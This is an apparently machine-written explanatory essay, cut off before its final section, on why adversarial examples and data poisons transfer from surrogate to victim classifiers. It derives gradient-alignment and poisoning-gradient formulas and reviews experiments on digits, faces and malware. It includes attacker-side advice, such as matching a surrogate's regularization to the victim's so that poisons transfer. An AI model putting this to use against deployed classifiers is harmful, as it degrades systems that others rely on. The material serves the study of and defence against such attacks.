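# Do explanations of adversarial-example transfer also explain why data poisoning transfers?

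## Test-time attacks, training-time attacks and three explanations of transfer

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Its most familiar targets are image classifiers, programs that use a picture's pixel values to assign it a label. The label depends on the classifier's parameters, which are often millions of numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label little weight. An attacker can change the picture given to a trained classifier, or tamper with the training examples before training.

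A classifier that tells handwritten 8s from 9s, in images of 784 grey pixels, can be attacked after training or during it. In an *evasion attack*, someone slightly alters the pixels of an 8 so that the trained classifier reads it as a 9. The altered image is called an *adversarial example*, and the classifier itself is unchanged. In a *poisoning attack*, someone puts altered digits into the training set so that the trained classifier misreads unaltered digits. Limits on the attacker keep both problems from being trivial. A *perturbation bound*, written ε, caps how much any pixel's value may change; a common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 255. A *poison budget* caps the share of the training data that the attacker may change or add.

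Poisoning attacks also differ in purpose. An *availability poison* is meant to lower the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test data. A *targeted poison* is meant to make it misclassify one chosen test input without changing its other behaviour. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) consider transferable availability poisons much harder to make, because changing a few predictions is a more modest goal than reducing accuracy overall.

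In practice an attacker rarely has the parameters of the model under attack, the *victim*. The attacker usually trains a stand-in, the *surrogate*, on similar data and builds the attack against that. If the attack also works on the victim, it *transfers*. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, the victim and the surrogate each learned from 5,900 images, with no images in common, and the attacker never queried the victim. An attack that uses the victim's own parameters is a *white-box* attack, and it is the baseline against which transferred attacks are compared.

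Transfer seems odd because the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model, without using the victim. For adversarial examples, researchers have offered three explanations: the two models' gradients point in similar directions, the two models rely on the same fragile patterns in the data, or the surrogate is simple enough that the attack does not depend on its quirks. Poisons also transfer, but it is much less clear whether they do so for the same reasons. Stating each explanation exactly helps show why.

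### The gradient account

Write $\ell(y,x,w)$ for the loss of the victim, with parameters $w$, on an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. The victim's *input gradient*, $g=\nabla_x\ell(y,x,w)$, is the derivative of that loss with respect to the pixels, with the parameters held fixed. It points in the direction of pixel change that raises the loss fastest. The surrogate has parameters $\hat w$ and its own input gradient, $\hat g=\nabla_x\ell(y,x,\hat w)$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a straight-line approximation to the victim's loss is

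$$\ell(y,x+\delta,w)\approx\ell(y,x,w)+\delta^\top g .$$

The attacker cannot compute $g$ but can compute $\hat g$, and so maximizes $\delta^\top\hat g$ over all perturbations of length at most ε. (Length here is the ordinary Euclidean one, which makes the algebra cleanest.) An inner product with a given vector is largest when $\delta$ points along that vector, so the surrogate's best perturbation is

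$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert_2}.$$

Putting this perturbation into the approximation for the victim gives the rise in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;\hat\delta^\top g\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert_2}\;=\;\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two input gradients. The perturbation length is the attacker's choice, the size of the input gradient is a property of the victim alone, and the cosine belongs to the pair. The size of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled. In a white-box attack the cosine is 1, so the cosine is the fraction of white-box damage that survives the move from surrogate to victim. Its name in the literature is *gradient alignment*.

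If the change to each pixel is bounded by $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, and the victim's loss rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i$. Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter, and agreement matters most at the pixels to which the victim is most sensitive. The linear approximation works best for linear models, because the direction of their gradient is the same everywhere up to sign. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a theorem that directly relates transfer between such models to their similarity.

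These cosines can be small in practice. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.141 between a ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 victim, two image networks of different design, on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. To first order, a transferred perturbation therefore does about a seventh of the damage of a white-box one. Yet at a bound of 8/255, attacks from such surrogates fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time. The explanation could be that the victim's input gradient is so large that a seventh of the white-box effect is enough to fool it. A cosine of 0.141 is also far above chance, because the images have 3,072 pixel values and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size.

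Demontis and colleagues found, for both digits and Android malware, that the higher the cosine between two models' input gradients, the closer the victim's error under a transferred attack came to its error under a white-box one. They also tested random forests, for which the cosine is undefined. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and it has no input gradient because its output jumps at thresholds and is flat in between. Small perturbations built on other models still fooled the forests. One tree, for example, labelled an image 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests resisted much better on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features of each program.

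Because ε multiplies the cosine in the formula, transfer rates can be a misleading guide to gradient alignment when perturbation size differs between surrogates. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system, constrained by a map of its neurons' connections, with ordinary convolutional networks. Input gradients were better aligned among the fly models, with a mean cosine of 0.14 against −0.08 among convolutional networks of equal size. When each perturbation was only as large as its surrogate required, attacks transferred less often between fly models than between convolutional networks, at rates of 0.15 and 0.29. At a common bound, they transferred more often between fly models, at rates of 0.61 and 0.50. The formula can explain this reversal. It is harder to explain why half of the attacks between convolutional networks succeeded at the common bound, since a negative cosine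 should *lower* the victim's loss. Some pairs may have had positive cosines despite the negative mean, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away.

That last possibility is the reason Demontis and colleagues add another quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss across training sets:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w)\big]^2 ,$$

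where the average runs over surrogates trained on different samples $D$ from the same source. The surrogate's loss is the surface that the attacker climbs. If the surface changes shape whenever someone redraws the training set, then the peak that the attacker reached was an accident of one sample, and the victim, which learned from another sample, probably has no peak there. Gradient size and variance permit comparison only between models from the same learning algorithm. The cosine permits comparison across algorithms.

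### Features that two models share

A cosine measures agreement without saying where the agreement comes from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the source in the data. They define a *feature* as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is *useful* to degree ρ > 0 if it correlates with the label,

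$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho ,$$

and *robustly useful* to degree γ > 0 if it still does so after an adversary has picked the worst allowed perturbation of every image,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ, including zero. It predicts the label on natural images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse that prediction.

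A linear feature shows how this can happen. Let $f(x)=v^\top x$ (after centring), with usefulness ρ, and let the adversary change each pixel by up to ε. The worst perturbation lowers $y\,f(x)$ by $\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert_1$, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and leaves a usefulness of $\rho-\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert_1$. If the feature puts a little weight on each of a thousand pixels, that sum can be large enough to make the remaining usefulness negative at an ε too small for anyone to see, whereas a feature that uses a few strongly informative pixels may survive the same attack.

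Standard training selects features that lower the loss, whether or not they are robust. A faint texture is as useful to a classifier as a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well. Non-robust features belong to the distribution that produced the images rather than to any one network, so two models trained on separate samples from that distribution will tend to use many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a shared feature reverses it for both models. In the linear case, sharing a feature also aligns the models' input gradients, since both gradients then contain a component along the same $v$. The feature account thus proposes a cause for the alignment measured in the gradient account, and evidence for one is often evidence for the other.

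The main support comes from training new models on relabelled adversarial images. Ilyas and colleagues made such images with a ResNet-50 and trained other architectures on them. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the search for these features to five medical image datasets.

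Not every adversarial example fits this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that other mechanisms might exist, and in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to count the exceptions. They attacked one network and tested the resulting examples on four copies of it, identical except for their random starting values. If the copies' outputs barely moved, they classed the example as an *adversarial bug*, a blind spot of one set of parameters rather than a manipulated feature of the data. On CIFAR-10, their most lenient cut-off classed 39.6% of successful attacks as bugs at a perturbation bound of 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. They also made examples designed not to transfer. After random crops, flips and colour changes of the kind used in training, 85.7% of these went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial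 examples.

The method uses transfer between copies to identify features of the data, so one should be careful about using these percentages to explain transfer. The crop-and-flip result is the more independent evidence. Together, the two results suggest that shared features explain most transfer at the bounds researchers usually choose, and less of it at very small bounds.

### Capacity, smoothness and the choice of surrogate

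*Surrogate capacity* is how complex a function the surrogate can fit. It depends on the architecture and on *regularization*, any penalty or restriction that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The case for low capacity follows from the variance $V$. A high-capacity surrogate has a jagged loss surface with many local peaks, and gradient ascent from the original image stops at a nearby one. The same model trained on a different sample may have no peak there, so the attack can fail even against that model. A strongly regularized surrogate has a smoother loss surface that changes less from sample to sample. Its peaks are broader and further from the original image, and other models are more likely to misclassify an adversarial example near the top of one.

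Demontis and colleagues tested this by training a strongly and a weakly regularized version of several kinds of classifier on the 8s and 9s. On average, the strongly regularized versions were better surrogates, most visibly at a medium perturbation length. This remained true when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Higher capacity in the victim, however, helps the attacker, because weakly regularized victims have larger input gradients and, by the formula above, are easier to fool.

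Later results on *adversarial training*, a defence in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, contradict the first half of that advice. Adversarial training makes the loss surface smoother, and larger training perturbations increase the effect. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a little adversarial training improves a surrogate but a lot makes it worse, so smoothness cannot be all that matters.

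They explain this as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and its gradient alignment with the victim. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over images. A small value means that the input gradient changes little as the image changes. They then prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer. When the surrogate's accuracy and the white-box success rate are controlled, the bound has roughly the form $C-k\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' input gradients over the data, $C$ and $k$ are positive, and a smoother surrogate raises the whole expression. Mild adversarial training makes the surrogate much smoother and reduces alignment only slightly. With stronger adversarial training, smoothness barely improves further but alignment keeps falling, they think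 because the training data have drifted away from the images that the victim learned from.

In measurements across surrogates trained in many ways, with a ResNet50 victim on CIFAR-10, the correlation between alignment and transfer success fell from 0.912 at a bound of 4/255 to 0.759 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.540 to 0.753. As the derivation would suggest, transfer depends almost entirely on direction near the original image, but over a longer distance it also matters whether that direction stays valid. Together, alignment and smoothness accounted for about 90% of the variation in transfer success at both bounds.

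The same experiments suggest that "regularize more" is poor advice, because two regularizers changed transfer in opposite directions even though the surrogate's architecture stayed the same. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and often improves accuracy on new images, cut transfer to the ResNet50 from 79.9% to 19.5% at 8/255 when used at its strongest setting. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favours parameters around which the loss is flat and does not change the training data, raised it to 97.5%.

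*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports a larger test, which adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared surrogates from that collection with ordinary ones. Ordinary victims kept 32.88% accuracy against examples from ordinary surrogates and 26.58% against examples from adversarially trained ones. For adversarially trained victims, the figures were 48.09% and 13.16%, respectively. Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes models rely on meaningful parts of an object, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, and that many models share these features. This is also a shared-feature account, but the shared features are *robust* ones. The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best, since it consists of a handful of attribution maps, which show which pixels influenced the output. The training perturbations were also small (2/255), in the range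 where a smoothness account would predict better transfer anyway.

The attack's bound of 16/255 is a further problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that perturbations of that size can damage an image enough to lower any model's accuracy, whether or not the models share a weakness. At 4/255, a basic gradient attack between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded 5.6% of the time when the adversarially trained model was the surrogate and 0.4% when the ordinary one was. The adversarially trained surrogate may well keep some advantage at small bounds, but a much less alarming one.

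Identical architecture did not help there, and other work also finds that training method separates models more than architecture does. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), dropping all ordinarily trained models from a group of surrogates had little effect on success against adversarially trained victims, and dropping all adversarially trained models had little effect on success against ordinarily trained ones. Dropping one architecture family usually hurt success against the other. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) samples one defended CIFAR-10 model from each tenth of a robustness ranking and reports no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. With about ten models, though, a correlation coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5 could still reflect a real effect, and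 the correlation would also be low if transfer rose and then fell as robustness increased.

For evasion attacks, the capacity account therefore still holds if it is restated as a claim about smoothness, though smoothness can compete with alignment. The original rule that the simplest surrogate is best holds within families of small classifiers and should not be extended to deep networks.

### What changes when the parameters move

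All of this takes the victim as given. The parameters $w$ appear in every formula above and none of the attacker's choices affects them. In poisoning the parameters are the very thing that the attacker is trying to change. Demontis and colleagues write the two problems in a common notation, here for a single altered image:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker maximizes | $\ell(y,\,x+\delta,\,w)$ over $\delta$ | $L(D_{\mathrm{val}},\,w^\star)$ over $x'$ |
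| Subject to | $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$ | $w^\star\in\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{tr}}\cup\{(x',y)\},\,w)$ |
| Parameters | fixed | a function of $x'$ |
| Altered image | the test input | one training example among many |

On the right, $x'$ is the poisoned image, $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the clean training data and $D_{\mathrm{val}}$ a set of clean images on which the attacker measures the damage. The lower line of the poisoning problem is training, which is itself an optimization problem, so the whole problem is called *bilevel*, or two-level. Each candidate $x'$ leads to a different trained model $w^\star$, and the attacker can compute the loss $L$ only after finding that model. For a targeted poison, the attacker replaces $L$ with an objective for the one chosen test image. A realistic attack optimizes many poisoned images at once, within the poison budget and usually within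 a perturbation bound.

The poisoned image never appears at test time, so it affects the victim's predictions only through the parameters. Training updates these using the *parameter gradient*, the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. The attacker needs the *poisoning gradient*, the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned image, taken through the whole of training. Both differ from the input gradient, so two trained networks could have closely aligned input gradients and still respond differently to the same new training example.

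Transfer also means something different in poisoning. In evasion, the surrogate and victim are two functions, and the attacker hopes that an input that causes an error in one will cause an error in the other. In poisoning, they are two training processes. The attacker has solved the lower problem with the surrogate's architecture, loss and optimizer, and the victim's owner will solve it with different ones. For deep networks, the notation $\arg\min$ is also misleading because it suggests a definite answer. Training stops at one of many low-loss points, and which one depends on the starting values, the order of the examples and the length of the run.

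### What each account predicts for poisons

Taken literally, the gradient account predicts that a poison transfers better between models whose input gradients are more closely aligned. But it is unclear which version of the victim to measure. Before training, the victim's weights are random, and after clean training, it is a model that the attack is supposed to prevent from existing. Demontis and colleagues address this by replacing the input gradient with the poisoning gradient. The algebra is then much the same, and the prediction becomes that poisons transfer in proportion to the cosine between the poisoning gradients of surrogate and victim.

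The feature account predicts that poisons work by carrying non-robust features of the natural data, attached to the wrong labels. Any model that would have learned those features from clean images will learn the false association from the poisoned ones, so such poisons should transfer about as widely as adversarial examples do. The account also makes a prediction that is easier to test. A poison built from patterns that predict nothing in clean data should not transfer especially well, because such patterns are not useful features under the definition. However, usefulness is relative to a distribution, and a poisoner edits the training distribution, so an invented pattern can predict the labels perfectly in the poisoned training set even if it is unrelated to them in the test set.

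The capacity account makes the clearest prediction of the three, which is that poison built on a smooth, low-capacity surrogate will transfer to the widest range of victims, whatever their own capacity. A poison that works best when the surrogate is as complex as the victim, or one that needs a large, unregularized surrogate, would count against this account.

An account that holds for evasion can fail for poisoning in three grades, and the differences between them matter for what one may conclude:

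- **The prediction is false.** The quantity exists for the poison in question, someone has measured or varied it, and transfer does not follow it. If poisons from low-capacity surrogates transferred worse than poisons from high-capacity ones, the capacity account would fail in this way.
- **The quantity is undefined.** There is nothing to measure, so the account makes no prediction, right or wrong. A poison that someone draws by hand, with no surrogate at all, has no surrogate gradient and no surrogate capacity.
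- **The account works only after redefinition.** A new quantity takes the place of the old one, and the prediction then holds. Swapping the input gradient for the poisoning gradient is a change of this sort.

Redefinition is the mildest of these failures and the easiest to abuse. Any of the explanations could be made to fit after the fact, given enough freedom to choose the gradient, the distribution or the meaning of "simple". A redefined explanation is credible only if its new quantity follows from how the poison affects training, and if measuring that quantity could have counted against the explanation.

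## Small classifiers where one formula covers both attacks

Some small classifiers, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, have exactly one set of weights that minimizes the training loss, and a competent optimizer reaches it from any starting values. The trained weights are then a function of the training data, so changing one pixel of one training image has a well-defined effect on them. Demontis and colleagues used this in the main attempt so far to explain evasion and poisoning with one theory. They kept their formula for evasion, replaced the input gradient with the poisoning gradient, and tested the result on small classifiers of digits and faces.

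### The poisoning gradient at convergence

At the minimum of the training loss, the parameter gradient is zero. Keeping only the poisoned image $x'$ and the parameters in the notation,

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x',w^\star)=0 .$$

Suppose the attacker changes the poisoned image by a small amount $dx'$ and trains again. The old parameters no longer satisfy the condition, because the altered image contributes a different gradient. Training ends at new parameters, $w^\star+dw$, where the total is zero once more. To first order, the change due to the pixels and the change due to the parameters must cancel:

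$$M^\top dx'+H\,dw=0,\qquad M=\nabla_{x'}\nabla_w\mathcal{L},\qquad H=\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}.$$

Hence $dw=-H^{-1}M^\top dx'$. The attacker's loss $L$, measured on clean validation images, depends on the poison only through the parameters, so it changes by $(\nabla_wL)^\top dw$. The poisoning gradient is therefore

$$G=-\,M\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_wL .$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, $\nabla_wL$, is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the validation loss fastest. An attacker who could edit the parameters directly would move them in this direction.

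The middle factor is the inverse of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The Hessian measures how steeply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their optimum. One altered image can move the parameters a long way in directions where the Hessian is small, but very little in directions where it is large, because moving that way would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

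The first factor, $M$, is the mixed derivative. It measures how each pixel of the poison affects the gradient that the poison contributes to each parameter. Since the order of differentiation does not matter, $M$ is also the rate at which the poison's input gradient changes with the parameters, though the input gradient itself is not in the formula.

The rest of the algebra is the same as for evasion. If the attacker moves the poison a distance $r$ along the surrogate's poisoning gradient, the victim's validation loss rises by about $r\lVert G\rVert\cos\theta$, where $G$ is the victim's poisoning gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the surrogate's. The paper still calls the poisoning gradients "input gradients" in its poisoning results, which makes the theory look more unified than it is.

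The derivation assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the loss is smooth. The Hessian is not invertible if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the training loss. The loss of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, has a kink, so the formula holds for an SVM only as long as no training point crosses the margin. Small regularized models come close to meeting these conditions, but a deep network typically stops short of a minimum and has many directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

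The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. It has about 615,000 entries for a linear classifier of 784-pixel digits, but a hundred trillion for a network with ten million parameters, which makes it impractical to store, let alone invert.

### Identical models that respond differently

A two-dimensional example shows how much the two kinds of alignment can differ. Let the surrogate and victim be least-squares models, with loss $\tfrac12(w^\top x-y)^2$ for each training point, and let the labels follow a linear rule without noise. Both models recover the rule exactly, so they have the same weights. They therefore also have the same input gradient, $(w^\top x-y)\,w$, and the cosine between their gradients is 1. Any evasion attack on the surrogate would transfer perfectly to the victim.

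But the models learned from different inputs. For least squares, the Hessian is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the training inputs, so it depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction but not on their labels. Suppose it is $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$ for the surrogate, whose inputs hardly vary along the first coordinate, and $\mathrm{diag}(100,100)$ for the victim.

The attacker wants to raise the prediction at the point $(1,10)$, so the objective is $L=w^\top(1,10)$ and its parameter gradient is $(1,10)$. The poison starts at the origin with label $-1$. At the origin it contributes no parameter gradient and adds nothing to the Hessian, so neither model has changed yet. The mixed derivative there is the prediction error times the identity matrix, and the error is $0-(-1)=1$. The poisoning gradients are then

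$$G_{\text{surrogate}}=-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
G_{\text{victim}}=-\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}0.01\\0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{0.01+0.01}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{0.0101}}\approx0.20 .$$

Moving the poison by 0.1 along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's prediction by about 0.002, whereas a white-box attack with the same step would raise it by about 0.010. The surrogate's data barely constrain its first weight, so nearly all of the attack's movement goes toward changing that weight. The victim's data contain a hundred times as much evidence about the same weight, so this movement does little to raise the victim's prediction.

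Poisoning gradients can also match when input gradients don't. If the poison is at the origin, the mixed derivative is the identity whatever the weights are. Two models with the same Hessian but weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ therefore have identical poisoning gradients, even though their input gradients are at right angles. So alignment of input gradients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a poison to transfer, even in linear models at an exact optimum.

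The example is also hard to explain with the feature account. The two models use the same features with the same weights, yet a poison built on one has little effect on the other. Transfer also depends on how tightly the rest of the training data constrain each feature's weight, and defining features by their correlation with the label leaves that out.

Regularization also acts through the Hessian. A penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ adds $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry. Suppose that both models now learn from the surrogate's data, but the victim has a penalty with $\lambda=100$ and the surrogate has none. The victim's Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(101,200)$, its poisoning gradient is about $-(0.0099,\,0.05)$, and the cosine between that gradient and the surrogate's is 0.29. If the attacker gives the surrogate the same penalty, the cosine returns to 1. A surrogate with no penalty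 overestimates how easily a poison can move the weakly determined weights, and one with too large a penalty underestimates it. The calculation favours a surrogate that is as simple as the victim, but gives no reason to prefer simple surrogates in general.

The effect should be large in the experiments that follow. In the logistic regression of Demontis and colleagues, the Hessian is an identity matrix plus $C$ times a term from the data, and $C$ is 10 in the weakly regularized version and 0.01 in the strongly regularized one. Training sets of 500 digits also cannot determine 784 weights, so in at least 284 directions only the penalty holds the weights in place. (Some of those directions matter little, since the pixels at the border of a digit are always black.)

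### Poisoned digits and faces

The attack in these experiments optimizes one poisoned image at a time, starting from an ordinary image and repeatedly moving it along the surrogate's poisoning gradient. The version for logistic regression was new. It maximizes the validation loss directly, while an earlier attack on logistic regression had a different objective.

The digits were again 8s and 9s. Each run used 500 training images, 1,000 validation images on which the attacker measured the damage, and 1,000 test images. The attacker added up to 125 poisoned images, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The results are averages over ten random splits. The face images came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of famous people. They showed the six people with the most pictures in LFW, and the classifiers learned to tell the most photographed person from the other five.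 The training, validation and test sets had 300 images each.

The eight surrogates were weakly and strongly regularized versions of four kinds of classifier: linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (least squares with a penalty) and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. The victims were these eight plus two random forests, two fully connected neural networks and a convolutional network. The authors tested poisons on the networks but built none against them, because they regarded efficient availability poisoning of neural networks as an open problem.

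As in evasion, white-box poisoning attacks harmed weakly regularized victims more than strongly regularized victims of the same kind. With 5% poison, the error of the weakly regularized linear SVM on digits rose from 4% to 30%, while that of the strongly regularized one rose only to 6%. The formula accounts for this because a stronger penalty enlarges the Hessian, which shrinks the poisoning gradient. But this protection can weaken as the amount of poison increases. With 20% poison, both ridge classifiers ended at 32% error, and the two logistic classifiers at 31% and 28%.

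### How well alignment predicts transfer

To test the redefined gradient account, Demontis and colleagues compared the cosine between each surrogate and victim's poisoning gradients with two outcomes. The first was the similarity of the poisons, measured as the correlation between the perturbation built on the surrogate and the one built on the victim. The second was the victim's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a white-box attack.

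| Correlation of gradient alignment with | Evasion, digits | Evasion, malware | Poisoning, digits | Poisoning, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two perturbations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Transferred error relative to white-box error | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Alignment correlates with transfer for both attacks, and all of these correlations are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. On digits, alignment accounts for about 83% of the variation in relative error for evasion and about 10% for poisoning. An attacker who used this cosine to choose surrogates for poisoning would do better than chance but still often choose badly.

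This is partly because the ratio uses total error, including the errors the victim makes without any attack. The strongly regularized linear SVM had 4% error on clean digits and 7% under a white-box attack with 10% poison, so a transferred poison that had no effect would still score 0.57. The ratio therefore has a narrower range and more noise when the victim is robust.

The formula is also less accurate for poisons. It is a linear approximation around the starting image, and the cosines were computed there. Poisons built on strongly regularized surrogates end up far from that image, with large, visible changes to the digit. Many poisoned images also act together, and each one changes the model that the next one will affect.

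Some results contradict the formula, which implies that a transferred attack can never beat a white-box one, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. With 20% poison, for example, the white-box attack on the strongly regularized linear SVM produced 9% error, while poisons from the strongly regularized logistic classifier produced 26%. The paper's suggested explanation is that a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to a better optimum of the victim's own objective. If so, the white-box attack got stuck at a poor optimum, and the baseline in the ratio was well below the highest error that poisoning could cause. Smoothness matters here much as it does in evasion, but because it helps the search for a poison rather than because it makes the surrogate more like the victim.

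### A different rule for choosing the surrogate

Strongly regularized surrogates were better on average for evasion. For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues report that the best surrogates are about as complex as the victim. This pattern is clearest when the surrogate and victim are the same kind of classifier. The table shows the victim's percentage test error with 20% poison. Without poison, the errors were 3–5% on digits and 13–17% on faces.

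| Victim | Digits, weakly regularized surrogate | Digits, strongly regularized surrogate | Faces, weakly regularized surrogate | Faces, strongly regularized surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weakly regularized | 29 | 10 | 47 | 23 |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularized | 6 | 9 | 19 | 30 |
| Logistic, weakly regularized | 32 | 37 | 43 | 45 |
| Logistic, strongly regularized | 8 | 26 | 35 | 42 |
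| Ridge, weakly regularized | 30 | 34 | 45 | 44 |
| Ridge, strongly regularized | 25 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| RBF SVM, weakly regularized | 42 | 10 | 44 | 25 |
| RBF SVM, strongly regularized | 4 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The matching surrogate did more damage in 13 of the 16 comparisons, including every SVM comparison, often by a wide margin there. The three exceptions were weakly regularized logistic and ridge victims, which the strongly regularized surrogate damaged slightly more. The paper notes more generally that strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates transferred well to linear victims of every kind. For example, poisons from the strongly regularized ridge classifier caused 41% error in the weakly regularized linear SVM, more than those from any other surrogate.

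So matching the surrogate's penalty to the victim's generally works, with one clear exception, and it works best within one family of classifiers. The least-squares calculation above suggests that matching works because it makes the surrogate's Hessian more like the victim's. The calculation cannot explain the exception, which may be another case of smoother surrogates leading the attacker to better optima.

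The variance of the surrogate's loss, which helped to explain why simple surrogates are better for evasion, mattered much less for poisoning. For SVMs its effect reversed, and surrogates with higher variance transferred better. On digits, the weakly regularized linear SVM caused an average error of 11% across all thirteen victims, against 6% for the strongly regularized one. The authors attribute the smaller role of variance to the poisoning objective, which varies little from one training sample to another for most classifiers, so alignment matters more. That is plausible, because the objective is a loss over a whole validation set and the chance variations of individual images partly cancel. In evasion, the attacker increases the loss on a single image, so there is no such averaging.

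On faces, the average transfer of weakly and strongly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly in any of the four families. The p-values ran from 0.11 to 0.75, where 0.75 corresponds to six wins against four over the ten splits. The authors attribute this to the small training sets. But this is a poor test of the matching rule, because if each victim is most vulnerable to a surrogate like itself, averaging over both kinds of victim will tend to cancel the effect, however strong it is. In the table, the matching surrogate won seven of the eight comparisons on faces, one more than on digits.

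The same test found significant differences on digits in all four families. Strong regularization improved the average transfer of logistic and ridge surrogates but reduced that of both kinds of SVM, so neither low nor high capacity was better across all four.

### Networks and forests as victims

In the digit experiments, poisons made with simple surrogates did not transfer well to every victim. Those from the strongly regularized logistic and ridge classifiers raised the linear victims' error to between 23% and 41%, but left all three neural networks at 3–5%, about the same as without an attack. The random forests' error never exceeded 6%, whichever surrogate the attacker used.

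Demontis and colleagues think these victims have enough capacity to fit the outlying poisoned images without changing how they classify the rest. A linear classifier cannot do that, because every weight it changes to fit one strange digit affects its predictions on all the others. A victim's extra capacity could therefore keep poisons from transferring. This obstacle has no counterpart in evasion, where an attack only has to find an error that the finished model already makes.

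Poisons from the weakly regularized linear SVM, which stay close to ordinary digits, still raised the networks' error from 4% to between 10% and 12%. Those images may be harder for a network to isolate from the digits around them, though the experiments did not test this.

The resistance largely disappeared on faces. Poisons from the strongly regularized logistic classifier raised the error of the two fully connected networks from 16% and 17% to 33%, and that of the random forests from 21% and 22% to 30% and 31%. The paper presents the face results as confirming its main findings on digits, but on this point they are closer to contradicting them. The face task was harder and had fewer training images, so a network had less clean data to counteract the poison. The capacity to absorb outliers probably explains only part of the resistance.

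These experiments support the gradient account only after the gradient is redefined. The redefinition is reasonable, since the new gradient follows from the training problem and the measured cosines could have shown no relation to transfer. But the redefined account predicts much less about poisons than the original does about adversarial examples. The experiments support the capacity account even less. It predicts that poisons from a simple surrogate will transfer to the widest range of victims, which is false for SVMs. The poisons that best fit this account, those from simple logistic and ridge surrogates, had no effect on networks trained on digits.

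For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues recommend finding out how strongly the victim is regularized and copying that strength, and they point to existing techniques for estimating it. An attacker who cannot do this is at a greater disadvantage than an evasion attacker would be, because the advice for evasion requires no knowledge of the victim.

### Attacks on neural networks since 2019

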